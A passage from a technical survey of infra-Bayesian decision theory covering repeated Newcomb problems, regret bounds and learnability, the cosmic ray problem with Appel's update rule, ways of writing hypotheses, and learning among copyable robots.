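Under the 100-round rule, a change of policy in round 1,000,000 affects no box before round 999,900. With γ = 0.99, moving the first difference 100 rounds earlier multiplies the distance by about 2.7, so policies that are very close still have very close results. Under the endless rule, the same change empties every box from round 1 onwards, no matter how late it comes.

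Omega may still look at the whole policy, as long as it gives distant choices little weight. For example, it could weight the choice k rounds ahead in proportion to 0.99ᵏ and fill the box with a probability equal to the weighted share of rounds in which the agent takes one box. All the choices more than 500 rounds ahead together then shift that probability by less than 0.01. An agent could learn nearly everything such an Omega responds to by making commitments of limited length.

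The endless rule also conflicts with the requirement that what a hypothesis allows over finite stretches of time must determine what it allows over infinite histories. After n rounds of taking one box, an agent that will continue forever looks exactly like one that will take both boxes in the next round. The agent that is about to take both has found every box empty, so the hypothesis has to allow n empty boxes in the first n rounds. Since this is true for every n, it would also have to allow an endless run of empty boxes, even for an agent that always takes one box. Murphy would choose that run, so always taking one box would be worth nothing, and the agent would settle for $1,000 a round.

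### A problem with no best policy

The endless rule has an obvious best policy, always taking one box, but some other discontinuous rules have none. Suppose Omega fills the opaque box in every round if the agent will ever take it alone, and otherwise leaves it empty in every round. The agent then wants to give up the $1,000 just once. If it does so in round n, it gets $1,001,000 in every other round. But later rounds count for less, so waiting until round n + 1 is slightly better. This is true for every n, yet an agent that waits forever gets only $1,000 a round, so no policy is best.

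As n grows, the policies "make the sacrifice in round n" converge to "never make it", because they agree with it until round n. Their values rise towards $1,001,000 a round, but the policy they converge to is worth $1,000. The continuity condition rules out such a drop.

Kosoy and Appel use this to prove that every hypothesis has a best policy. They start with a sequence of policies whose guarantees approach the highest possible value. The agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step, so some of these policies must agree with one another for longer and longer, and these converge to a single policy. By continuity, that policy's guarantee equals the highest value. The condition is not necessary, since the endless rule has a best policy without meeting it. But without the condition, an agent might have no best policy to measure its performance against.

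### What an ordinary learner does

In these examples, the agent already knows Omega's rule. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that have to learn from experience how the world responds to them, and describes how a fair-looking experiment can mislead such an agent. A self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful days have fewer accidents, which outweighs the longer journeys. But once people know that these cars always drive carefully, they cut in front of them. Journeys take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment missed this because it measured the effect of careful *actions*, not of a careful *policy*.

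The learners in their analysis estimate the value of each action, usually take the one with the highest estimate, and try the others less and less often. In their version of Newcomb's problem, Omega knows only the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the box with that same probability. Taking one box pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both pays 15 or 5. One box therefore pays 10p on average and both boxes pay 10p + 5. The agent's overall average is

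p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when it always takes one box. But a learner that nearly always takes one box finds, whenever it tries both, that both pay 5 more. It shifts towards taking both, Omega fills the box less often, and the average falls from 10 to 5.

Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the action with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action the agent takes under it is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring too early can keep taking one box, because it never finds out that taking both would pay more.

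Kosoy concedes that an ordinary learner takes one box in a different version of the problem, where Omega foresees the action itself, even when the agent is only exploring. The learner then finds one box empty each time it takes both. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a learner that always favours one action can't do that. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even a learner that adjusts its probabilities gradually almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, and when the learner is near that policy, its updates move its probabilities away from it.

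They mostly assume their own continuity condition, which is that rewards and transitions vary continuously with the agent's action probabilities. They note that without this condition there may be no best policy. They think it is realistic because even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the action probabilities by running the code repeatedly, and such estimates change smoothly as those probabilities change.

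### Regret and learnability

An infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies, so it can see that always taking one box is better even if each single action seems to favour taking both. To say what it means for such an agent to learn, Kosoy and Appel define the regret of a policy π under a hypothesis Θ as

R(π, Θ, U) = max over π* of E_Θ(π*)(U) − E_Θ(π)(U).

Here E_Θ(π)(U) is the lowest expected reward that Murphy can force on an agent that follows π. Regret is therefore how far this guarantee falls short of the best one available under the hypothesis, not how much more the agent might have earned in the true environment.

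Let U_γ be the discounted total reward when the discount factor is γ. A family of hypotheses Θ₁, Θ₂, … is *learnable* if there is a policy π_γ for each γ such that, for every i,

R(π_γ, Θ_i, U_γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The policy may depend on γ, because the agent knows how patient it is, but it has to work for every hypothesis in the family. Patience matters because the agent needs time to learn which hypotheses hold. The first 100 rounds make up 63% of the total discounted weight when γ is 0.99, but only 1% when γ is 0.9999.

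Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses: Omega correctly predicts the choice in each round, or the opaque box is always full. The agent can take both boxes in round 1, then take one box forever if the opaque box was empty and both forever if it was full. If the box is always full, this policy has no regret. If Omega predicts the choices, the agent loses $999,000, but only in round 1. On a scale where $1,001,000 is 1, that is a regret of 0.998(1 − γ), which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the pair of hypotheses is learnable.

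Suppose instead that once the agent has taken both boxes, Omega leaves the opaque box empty in every later round. If the agent takes both boxes to test this, it may lose a million dollars in every later round. If it never tests, and the opaque box is in fact always full, it gives up $1,000 in every round. That is a regret of only about 0.001, but it doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more patient. No policy makes the regret vanish in both cases, so this pair of hypotheses isn't learnable.

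Kosoy and Appel state in Proposition 12 that an agent learns any learnable family of hypotheses if it gives each hypothesis a positive prior weight and follows the best policy for that prior. It therefore needs no special method for learning. The same is true of Bayesian agents and ordinary environments.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value under the prior is the weighted average of its values under the separate hypotheses, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking. Let ζ_i be the weight of Θ_i, let π_γ be the policies that show the family to be learnable, and let π*_γ be the best policy for the prior. Since π*_γ has at least as high an average value as π_γ, its average regret is no higher:

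ζ_i R(π*_γ, Θ_i, U_γ) ≤ Σ_j ζ_j R(π*_γ, Θ_j, U_γ) ≤ Σ_j ζ_j R(π_γ, Θ_j, U_γ).

The sum on the right goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Finitely many hypotheses have nearly all the weight, and their regrets all become small when γ is close enough to 1. The other hypotheses contribute little because no regret exceeds 1. So the regret under each hypothesis also goes to 0. For example, if the average regret is 0.0001 and a hypothesis has a weight of 0.01, the regret under that hypothesis is at most 0.01.

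If several hypotheses are true of the world, a patient agent earns at least about what the most favourable of them guarantees. But Proposition 12 doesn't establish which families are learnable, how long learning takes or how to compute the best policy. The agent may need enormous patience to earn what a hypothesis with a tiny weight guarantees.

### When repetition exposes false predictions

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's 2025 series, ends with a theorem about repeated problems with predictors. In her model, each round lasts a fixed number of steps, and Murphy may choose a new prediction at the start of each round. When the agent contradicts a prediction, the calculation also excludes the losses from earlier rounds.

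Let ν be the true problem, M her model of it, and L_γ the discounted total loss, which the agent tries to keep low. If the problem is pseudocausal in her sense, then

|min over π of E_M(L_γ | π) − min over π of E_ν(L_γ | π)| → 0 as γ → 1.

A family of policies that approaches the optimum in her model also approaches the optimum in the true repeated problem. So a sufficiently patient agent that includes her model in a learnable family of hypotheses will do nearly as well as the best policy for the true problem.

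The first half of the proof shows that the lowest loss in the model can't be below the true one, because Murphy can always predict correctly. For the other half, suppose the agent plays the best one-round policy in every round, with a true expected loss of L*. Murphy can push the loss in a round above L* only with a false prediction, and pseudocausality ensures that every such harmful prediction has some chance of exposure. Since there are finitely many predictions, the probability that a harmful one escapes exposure is at most some number s < 1.

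After m harmful predictions, at most sᵐ of the probability remains, so the expected loss can't exceed sᵐ. The harmful rounds also add at most 1 − γᵐ, the total weight of the first m rounds, to the loss. With s = 0.99 and γ = 0.999999, the expected loss is below 0.0001 if Murphy makes more than 1,000 harmful predictions. If he makes 1,000 or fewer, they add at most 0.001. In both cases, he can't raise the agent's loss more than 0.001 above L*.

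In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, s would be 1, so the argument fails and Murphy can leave the box empty in every round.

The noisy version, in which Omega has a 1% chance of filling the box by mistake, is pseudocausal. The table extends the earlier two-round calculation to longer series and shows the average reward per round that Gelb's model guarantees when the large box can hold $1,000,000 and the small one holds $1,000.

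| Rounds | One box if full, both if empty | Always both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $20,900 | $11,000 |
| 100 | $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | $964,000 | $11,000 |
| 10,000 | $997,000 | $11,000 |

Murphy loses 1% of the remaining probability with each false prediction. Over 1,000 rounds, he does best with about 100 false predictions. From about 100,000 rounds on, he loses more than he gains from even one, and the guarantee equals the true $1,000,000. This is the only problem Gelb models in which the best policy depends on the number of rounds.

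The theorem doesn't cover the 100-round rule. In Gelb's model, Omega considers the policy only up to the end of the current round. Under the 100-round rule, Omega looks ahead from every round, so the periods overlap and can't be treated as separate problems.

### How fast regret can shrink

Proposition 12 and Gelb's theorem are about limits. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves how quickly an agent can learn with a simpler kind of hypothesis. In each of T rounds, the agent takes an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *model* gives a convex set of distributions over observations for each action. In each round, nature may pick any distribution from the set for the agent's action, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret under a true model is T times the model's best one-round guarantee, minus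 the expected total reward.

Their algorithm needs an estimator, a procedure that predicts the result of each action from past rounds. It discards models that have disagreed with the predictions too often. It then draws its next action from a distribution chosen to keep regret low under the models it can't yet tell apart. Its regret is at most

2T · D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

β limits how much the predictions differ from a true model over all T rounds, and α limits how much they overestimate rewards. Each limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient* D(ε) measures how much regret per round the agent must risk when its predictions can distinguish models only to within about ε.

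Overestimation needs its own limit because a prediction can be consistent with a true model and still be too high. Suppose a true model implies that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. If the actual average is 0.8 and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, the predictions never conflict with the model, but the agent expects 0.1 too much reward each time.

For a finite list of models, Appel and Kosoy build the estimator as a prediction market. Each model is a bettor that profits when the model is true and the market's odds disagree with it. Another bettor profits whenever the odds overestimate the reward. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore profit forever, so the errors must stay small. With N models, β is at most ln(2N/δ), and α grows in proportion to √T. If δ is 0.001, the bound on β is 14.5 for a thousand models and 21.4 for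 a million.

Appel and Kosoy apply the method to problems with S states and A actions per state, in episodes of H steps, where nature may choose each transition from a set. The regret over T episodes is at most of order √(H²S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The new bound assumes that nature has a permitted way of behaving under which the expected reward remaining in an episode never exceeds 1. The earlier work did not make this assumption. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows as √T.

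More generally, they show that if D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T raised to an exponent less than 1. Their algorithm achieves such a bound when D(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and a good enough estimator exists.

These results cover causal hypotheses made of ordinary probability distributions. In these hypotheses, nature can react to the past and the current action but not to what the agent would do in later rounds, and the sets of distributions have no guaranteed values or missing probability. The bounds therefore don't apply to Gelb's model.

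The general theorem may reach further, because Appel and Kosoy allow an "action" to be a whole policy for one episode, and a model can assign any convex set to each action. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is then a choice among four actions, and the agent can learn how Omega treats each policy by trying different ones in different episodes. This requires neither Nirvana nor exposed predictions. Appel and Kosoy don't discuss this use. It would require Omega to look no further ahead than the current episode, and also to know which policy the agent draws, because their algorithm draws policies at random.

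Work on learning in Newcomb-like problems is at an early stage. *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (2025) acknowledges that its results implicitly rely on causal decision theory, and leaves open how prediction and optimisation interact in problems like Newcomb's. Aryal and colleagues, whose program had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem, report that their regret bounds grow linearly with the number of rounds, so they don't show that the average regret per round shrinks with experience.

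## The cosmic ray problem: describing the agent from outside

A belief function takes the agent's policy as an input, but many descriptions of the world do not. A history of a town, for example, records the weather and what the residents did, including the agent if it lives there. To make a decision using such a description, the agent has to suppose that it takes some action and see what follows. Evidential agents reason this way, and it can mislead them about actions they hardly ever take.

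### An action that looks like a symptom

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the standard example in 2017 and named it the *cosmic ray problem*. An agent may take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes its brain and makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If it learns that this has happened, it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Suppose an evidential agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. It would take the $100 only if a ray had struck, so it expects taking the $100 to mean a $1,000 bill and a net loss of $900. It therefore takes the $1. Its belief is accurate, since rays are the only reason it ever takes the $100. But an agent that believes it almost always takes the $100 is equally accurate. For that agent, taking the $1 would indicate a ray strike and a net loss of $999. Evidential theory therefore supports either habit, and the agent's initial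 belief about itself determines which one it has.

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the difficulty to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who in 1977 discussed agents that are certain of their own actions. An evidential agent that is certain to take the $1 can't evaluate taking the $100, because it would have to condition on an event of probability 0. The usual defence is that no agent should be so certain, since a stray cosmic ray could always make it do something else. In the cosmic ray problem, the evidential agent allows for this possibility and still goes wrong. Causal agents and agents that follow functional decision theory take the $100, because under both theories a merely statistical link between an action and a ray is no reason to avoid the action.

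Conditional expectations are usually a good estimate of what an action will lead to, but *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* notes that they may be nonsense for an action the agent almost certainly won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, an agent that is sure it will take $5 can have any estimate for taking $10. One possible fix is to make every action a little more likely. *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that the agent's estimate for taking the $10 becomes perfect once it gives that action any positive probability, and uses this to design an evidential agent that always takes the $10.

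That cure doesn't carry over to cosmic rays, where the agent's estimates are already accurate. Suppose rays strike with probability r, and the agent also takes the $100 as a deliberate experiment with probability ε. Taking the $100 then has an average payoff of about

100 − 1,000 × r/(r + ε).

This is better than $1 only if experiments are at least nine times as common as rays. If rays strike once in a million decisions and the agent experiments once in a billion, it still expects to lose $899 by taking the $100. More frequent experiments would help, but they could be disastrous if some actions are dangerous.

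### Updating on one's own action

Appel returned to the problem in 2021 with a version in which the agent receives 0.4 for going left, 0.5 for going right, and 0 if a cosmic ray made the choice. The agent assigns probability 0.999 to going left with no ray and 0.001 to going right because of a ray. Ordinary conditioning on each action gives an expected reward of 0.4 for left and 0 for right, so an evidential agent goes left.

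Appel changes the way the agent updates on its own action. It does not rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and it gives every case that the action excludes the highest possible value, which is 1. If P(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a, the action is worth

P(a) × E(U | a) + (1 − P(a)) × 1 = 1 − P(a) × (1 − E(U | a)).

Going left is now worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006 and going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999, so the agent goes right.

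In the earlier problem with a coin and two reward rules, the agent gave excluded cases their actual expected reward. Dynamic consistency required this because the agent's plan still applied in the branch that did not happen. Appel thinks updating on an action is different, because an agent that supposes it goes right no longer cares what would have happened if it had gone left. It needs a fixed value for those cases, and the obvious candidates are 0 and 1.

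A value of 0 would bring back the earlier trouble with small weights, because Murphy would pick the distribution under which the agent hardly ever takes the action. A value of 1 leads Murphy to pick the distribution under which the agent usually takes the action, which is the one to use for judging the action's consequences. Suppose two distributions give an action probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the action earns 0.5 under both. The totals are 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so Murphy picks the second distribution.

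Leaving out the rescaling would not affect the choice of a Bayesian who had made one observation, because it would change the value of every option by the same factor. It matters here because the two actions have very different probabilities. Appel leaves it out because the agent updates one description separately on each possible action and may later need to recombine the results, which it could not do if it had rescaled each by a different factor.

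### Acting against a forecast

By the formula above, an agent with a single distribution favours the action with the lowest product of probability and expected shortfall from 1, so it has a reason to do whatever it considers least likely. Suppose it gives probability q to going left with no cosmic ray and 1 − q to going right because of a ray. Left is then worth 1 − 0.6q and right is worth q, so the agent goes right whenever it is confident enough that it will go left (q > 0.625).

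Decision theorists call this *diagonalising* against a prediction, and some earlier theories do it on purpose. An agent that chooses by searching for proofs may be designed to take any action it can prove it won't take. Other agents take an action whenever its probability falls below some tiny threshold. These rules keep an agent from rejecting an action only because it never tries it. Appel's update has the same effect over a much wider range of probabilities.

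This could be catastrophic. Suppose an agent in charge of nuclear weapons is 99% sure that it will hold its fire, and expects a reward of 0.9 if it does and 0 if it launches. Holding fire is worth 1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.901, while launching is worth 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. The agent launches because it weights the loss from launching by only 0.01, the probability it gave to launching.

Appel's answer is to give the agent a set of distributions instead of a single one that includes a forecast of its own action. For each action, the set should contain at least one distribution in which that action is likely. Adding a distribution in which the agent is certain to launch and gets a reward of 0 lowers the value of launching to 0 and leaves the value of holding fire at 0.901. The table applies the same idea to the cosmic ray problem.

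| Distributions in the hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left without a ray (0.999) or right because of a ray (0.001) | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| (a) Left without a ray, for certain; (b) right with a ray, for certain | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| (a) Left without a ray (0.999) or right because of a ray (0.001); (b) right without a ray (0.999) or left because of a ray (0.001) | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

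The bottom row represents the problem as Yudkowsky and Soares intended it. The agent may intend either direction, and a ray occasionally reverses its choice. It goes right because it expects about 0.5 there. The middle row represents a world in which going right causes the rays, so the agent is correct to go left. In the top row, it goes right only to defy the forecast.

An agent that has always intended to go left can't tell from its record whether the top or the bottom row is the better description, because both fit a record of 99.9% uneventful left turns and 0.1% right turns with a ray. It needs another source for an account of what happens when it intends to go right. A causal agent also needs this account and gets it from its causal graph. Appel's update removes the self-fulfilling fear of rays, but the agent goes right for a good reason only if its hypothesis includes that account.

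A distribution can also affect an action's value even if it makes the action fairly unlikely. Suppose the agent certainly takes an action and earns 0.8 under one distribution, while under another it takes the action with probability 0.3 and earns only 0.1 when it does. The first distribution gives a value of 0.8 and the second gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, so Murphy picks the second.

A prior over several hypotheses also makes the agent less likely to defy forecasts. If the agent gives weight 0.1 to a hypothesis under which it never launches, and 0.9 to one under which it can launch for a reward of 0, launching is worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The agent will then defy a forecast only if hypotheses with much of the weight agree on it, or if defying it loses little reward.

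Appel justifies giving an agent Knightian uncertainty about its own decision by comparing the agent to an adversary of its own beliefs. The agent can read whatever probability those beliefs give to an action, do some further computation and act against it. The part of the agent that forms beliefs therefore can't predict the agent's decisions any better than it could predict those of an opponent with more computing power.

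### Why a contradiction has the highest value

The value of 1 for excluded cases looks like Nirvana under another name. Appel showed that it follows from the way infradistributions are ordered.

One infradistribution is below another in this order if its set of a-measures is contained in the other's. A smaller set gives Murphy fewer options, so the infradistribution assigns values that are at least as high. The union of two sets represents "one or the other", and its value for any reward function is the lower of the two sets' values. The intersection combines two pieces of information, and its value is at least as high as that of either set. The set of all distributions is at the top of the order. It rules out no distribution, so it values each reward function at that function's minimum.

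The bottom element, written ⊥, is the intersection of all the sets. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, this intersection is empty, so Murphy has nothing to pick. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so a contradiction has infinite value. This makes sense for a guarantee, because "the agent gets at least x in every remaining case" is true for any x if no cases remain.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the intersection is not empty. Infradistributions are upper-complete, so if we take an a-measure in one and move weight from a history into the guaranteed value b, the result is also in that infradistribution. Moving all the weight of a probability distribution gives the a-measure with no weight on any history and b = 1. Every infradistribution contains this a-measure, so ⊥ does too, and ⊥ therefore values every reward function at 1. Whether Nirvana is worth infinity or 1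 thus depends on the range chosen for rewards.

We can now describe updating on an event without choosing a value for the excluded cases. The update leaves every outcome that fits the event as it is and replaces every other outcome with ⊥. A reward function f keeps its value on the outcomes that fit, and every other outcome gets the value 1 because it is now ⊥. Appel's Proposition 1 shows that this is the same as the update used for the cosmic ray problem.

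Because Omega predicts accurately, Newcomb's problem seen from outside has two possible histories: the agent takes one box and finds $1,000,000, or it takes both and gets $1,000. If the agent supposes that it takes one box, the history in which it takes both becomes a contradiction with the highest possible value, so Murphy has to pick the history with $1,000,000. If it supposes that it takes both, he has to pick the one with $1,000. The Nirvana construction gives the same values, but this approach gets them without writing policies into environments or adding an imaginary reward.

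The infinite version discards any distribution that gives even a slight probability to an action other than the one supposed. In the bottom row of the cosmic ray table, neither distribution makes either action certain. Supposing either action therefore discards both distributions, so left and right both have infinite value and the agent cannot choose sensibly between them. With a prior over several hypotheses, a single hypothesis that assigns infinite value to going against a forecast outweighs all the others.

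### Four ways to write a hypothesis

The outside description of Newcomb's problem and its belief function contain the same information in different forms. Appel distinguishes outside, or third-person, hypotheses, which treat the agent's actions as part of what happens, from first-person hypotheses, which take those actions as an input. Appel also distinguishes hypotheses of either kind by whether they cover whole histories at once or proceed step by step.

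| Viewpoint | Extent | What the hypothesis consists of | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Whole histories | An infradistribution over complete histories of the world | The agent takes one box and it is full, or takes both and the opaque one is empty |
| Outside | Step by step | An infradistribution over starting states, and a rule for the next state | Omega makes a forecast, and the agent acts as forecast |
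| Agent's | Whole histories | A belief function | $1,000,000 for one box, $1,000 for both |
| Agent's | Step by step | An infradistribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the next observation and state for each action | Omega makes a forecast; acting as forecast brings the money, and acting otherwise is a contradiction |

The last form is an *infra-POMDP*, which generalises the POMDP by allowing sets of a-measures in place of probabilities. The POMDP is the model with hidden states that Gelb adapted for problems with predictors.

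The agent converts an outside hypothesis into a belief function by supposing each policy in turn, updating on it and extracting the actions and observations. For the step-by-step forms, it updates on each action as it occurs. Converting a belief function into an outside hypothesis requires a description that doesn't forecast what the agent will do, so one takes the union of the outcomes for every policy or action. Appel describes the result as a view of the world in which the agent has free will.

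Running a step-by-step hypothesis's rule forever turns it into a hypothesis about whole histories, with the agent's policy supplying the actions where they are an input. Converting in the other direction is harder, and Appel knew of no general method. The 2021 theorems use a trick that always works. The entire history goes into the starting state, as the destiny from Appel's account of pseudocausal hypotheses, and each step reveals a little more of it. In the first-person version, an action that the destiny doesn't contain leads to ⊥.

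For suitable hypotheses, these translations agree, so converting any form to any other gives the same result by either route. An outside hypothesis must remain unchanged when it is turned into a belief function and back. The single distribution for the cosmic ray problem fails this requirement. It gives the agent an expected reward of 0.999 × 0.4 = 0.3996, but after the round trip the lowest value is 0.4006, because the forecast of the agent's action has become a guaranteed value. The set in which the agent either certainly goes left or certainly goes right with a ray comes back unchanged. It describes each action without assigning odds to which one the agent will take.

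### What a state of the world must contain

Appel used these translations to redefine the three types of hypothesis by asking what the hidden state must contain for the four forms to agree.

For a causal hypothesis, the state is a *deterministic environment*, which fixes the observation that follows each possible sequence of actions. The agent's choice matters because the environment responds to it, and contradictions never arise because every action has a definite result. Chance and Knightian uncertainty both concern which environment the agent is in.

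To test whether a belief function is causal, we find, for each policy, all the infradistributions over environments that could produce its permitted outcomes. We then intersect these sets across all policies. The belief function is causal if playing each policy against the result gives back the original belief function. This definition replaces Condition C, and the bribe problem fails it for the same reason that it fails Condition C.

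For a pseudocausal hypothesis, the state is a destiny, and the agent's choice matters because it contradicts some destinies. The state doesn't record the agent's policy, so a predictor may be wrong about that policy. The new definition requires that such mistakes never help Murphy. Suppose the world treats the agent as following π when it actually follows π′, and each exposed mistake is worth 1. For every reward function, the agent must do at least as well as if the world had correctly predicted π′. If exposed mistakes have infinite value, this requirement becomes the idea behind Condition P, that results can't depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability 0.

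For an acausal hypothesis, the state is a policy together with a history that the policy can produce. The policy is a fact about the world from the start, and anything in the world may respond to it. By choosing a policy, the agent narrows down the starting states it could be in, and the destiny then unfolds. This state space can represent any belief function. But the number of policies is enormous, and a distribution spread over many of them gives each one very little probability. By the earlier formula, every policy is then worth almost 1, and small differences in probability can outweigh large differences in reward. Acausal hypotheses that describe the agent from outside therefore need Knightian uncertainty about the policy even more than the other kinds do.

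Two theorems about infra-POMDPs apply to hidden states of any kind. Theorem 4 shows that running an infra-POMDP against each policy produces a pseudocausal belief function, up to a final rescaling, if the rule for the next state meets some technical conditions. One of these conditions is that the rule never values a constant reward at less than that constant. Theorem 6 shows that the belief function is causal if the rule always returns a set of ordinary probability distributions.

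Theorem 4 explains why transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is awkward. A world that responds only to actions, one step at a time, can't produce this problem, no matter how much its hidden state contains. The acausal version must first condition the starting state on the agent's whole policy, an operation separate from letting the world run.

Theorem 6 turns pseudocausal hypotheses into causal ones by relabelling, which replaces the long construction of 2020. In the step-by-step form of a pseudocausal hypothesis, a contradicted destiny leads to ⊥, which is not a set of probability distributions. The relabelling replaces ⊥ with Nirvana, an ordinary state that the agent can never leave, and the reward function gives any history that reaches Nirvana a total of 1. Every step now returns a set of probability distributions, so the hypothesis is causal, and each policy keeps its value. This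 Nirvana makes the whole history worth 1 however late the agent arrives. Appel left it to later work to prove similar results for a Nirvana that gives a reward of 1 only from the agent's arrival onward.

Hidden states may also matter more here than in ordinary probability theory. Any POMDP with ordinary probabilities looks the same to the agent as some environment that depends only on past actions and observations. Appel reported preliminary results suggesting that this equivalence fails for sets of distributions. If so, hidden states would allow observable behaviour that no rule based on the visible history could produce. The results did not yet have an intuitive explanation.

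### What acausal hypotheses lose in translation

Deleting the policy from each state and keeping only the history turns an acausal hypothesis into a pseudocausal one. This allows Omega to be wrong, so in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the policy "take one box if it is full and both if it is empty" falls in value from $100 to $1, as it does in the Nirvana construction.

How much this matters depends on how likely the agent is to expose a false prediction and how much that prediction changes what happens. In Appel's example, the Egyptian god Anubis judges an agent after its death and either sends it to a pleasant afterlife or has it devoured. His decision depends entirely on what the agent would do in some very unlikely situation in that afterlife. Murphy can have Anubis misjudge the agent with only a tiny risk that it reaches the situation and proves Anubis wrong.

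Appel calls a hypothesis made of ordinary probability distributions *x-pseudocausal*, for a number x above 0 and at most 1, if for all policies π and π′ and every μ in Θ(π),

μ(histories that π′ cannot produce) ≥ x · min over ν ∈ Θ(π′) of d(μ, ν).

The left side is the probability that an agent following π′ exposes the false prediction π. On the right, d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. If the condition holds and no ordinary outcome has a reward above x, deleting the policies leaves every value unchanged. In other words, the reward for a contradiction must be at least 1/x times the best ordinary reward.

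The table applies this condition to problems from earlier sections. It shows the false prediction that is hardest to expose relative to its effect.

| Problem | Chance of exposure | Distance | Largest x | Value of a contradiction, relative to the best ordinary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, fair coin | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Counterfactual mugging, 10% chance of heads | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
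| XOR blackmail | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Transparent Newcomb, Omega wrong 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0101 | 99 |
| Transparent Newcomb, perfect Omega | 0 | 1 | none | no value is enough |

These values are sufficient for any reward function, but smaller ones may be enough for a particular reward function. In XOR blackmail, giving a contradiction no more reward than the best ordinary outcome already leads to the right answer, because the false predictions that are hard to expose happen to spare the agent a loss.

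The higher the value of a contradiction relative to ordinary rewards, the more the agent gains by defying any forecast of its behaviour. If a hypothesis contains such a forecast, a value high enough to handle rare tests correctly also makes the agent more likely to take an action simply because it was forecast to be unlikely.

### What Appel would discard from 2020

Appel now finds the 2020 post on belief functions somewhat embarrassing and attributes its clutter of conditions and special devices to haste. Much of the clutter came from giving Nirvana infinite reward while other rewards stayed between 0 and 1. With rewards in that range, the mathematics gives a contradiction a value of 1, so a contradiction with infinite reward had to be treated as a separate kind of event with its own rules. In the 2021 account, the range of rewards determines the value of a contradiction. That account doesn't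 use surmeasures, and some acausal hypotheses have no faithful pseudocausal form in it.

The definition also no longer includes partial policies. A theorem in the 2020 post showed that what happens under complete policies determines what happens under partial ones, so a belief function now needs to cover only complete policies. The 2020 proofs worked directly with sets of a-measures instead of the equivalent functionals.

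To set the scale, the 2020 definition mistakenly required the best policy to be worth 1 if every history had a reward of 1. The corrected version requires this of the worst policy, because otherwise the outside description built from all the policies together might not be an infradistribution.

Appel also weakened the continuity condition. A guarantee may now fall suddenly in the limit of a series of ever more similar policies, though it still may not rise suddenly. This is enough for the translations, but it no longer ensures that a best policy exists, as the 2020 condition did. For example, the Omega described earlier fills the opaque box in every round if the agent will ever take it alone. If the hypothesis leaves open what Omega does when the agent never will, the guarantee falls only in the limit, so the weaker condition permits the hypothesis even though it has no best policy.

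## A robot that can be copied: the boundary that belief functions keep

A belief function assumes one agent with one policy and one history that only grows. Kosoy has described a population of robots for which this assumption fails. Each robot is an ordinary reinforcement learner, but the environment can copy it or delete parts of its memory.

Suppose that each of 100 robots sees c or d with equal probability, and that every robot that sees c then becomes ten robots. On average, 500 robots then remember c and 50 remember d. After a second round, about 83% of the robots remember seeing c twice, although the physical probability of two c's in a row is 25%. On average, c makes up 10/11 of the past observations of a robot picked at random.

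A robot could learn that c has a probability of 10/11, which is false of the physical process but correct for a typical robot. But later copying changes what a typical robot remembers. Right after the first observation, half of the robots remember c, and a moment later 91% do, so no single distribution over histories is right at both times. In one of Kosoy's examples, the share of robots that remember a particular early observation is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, 3/5 and 5/8 as the population grows. It settles at about 0.618, and a Bayesian can use that value. The same is true of any population with finitely many states, if every state can lead to every other and the robots have no choice of action.

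When a robot can make choices, there may be no single probability to settle on. Suppose a robot can toss a coin, which puts it in state 0 or state 1, and can press one of two buttons. The first button copies a robot that is in state 0, and the second copies a robot that is in state 1. The table starts with 100 robots that have each just tossed a coin.

| | After the toss | Then first button | Then second button |
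|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that remember landing in state 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Robots that remember landing in state 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
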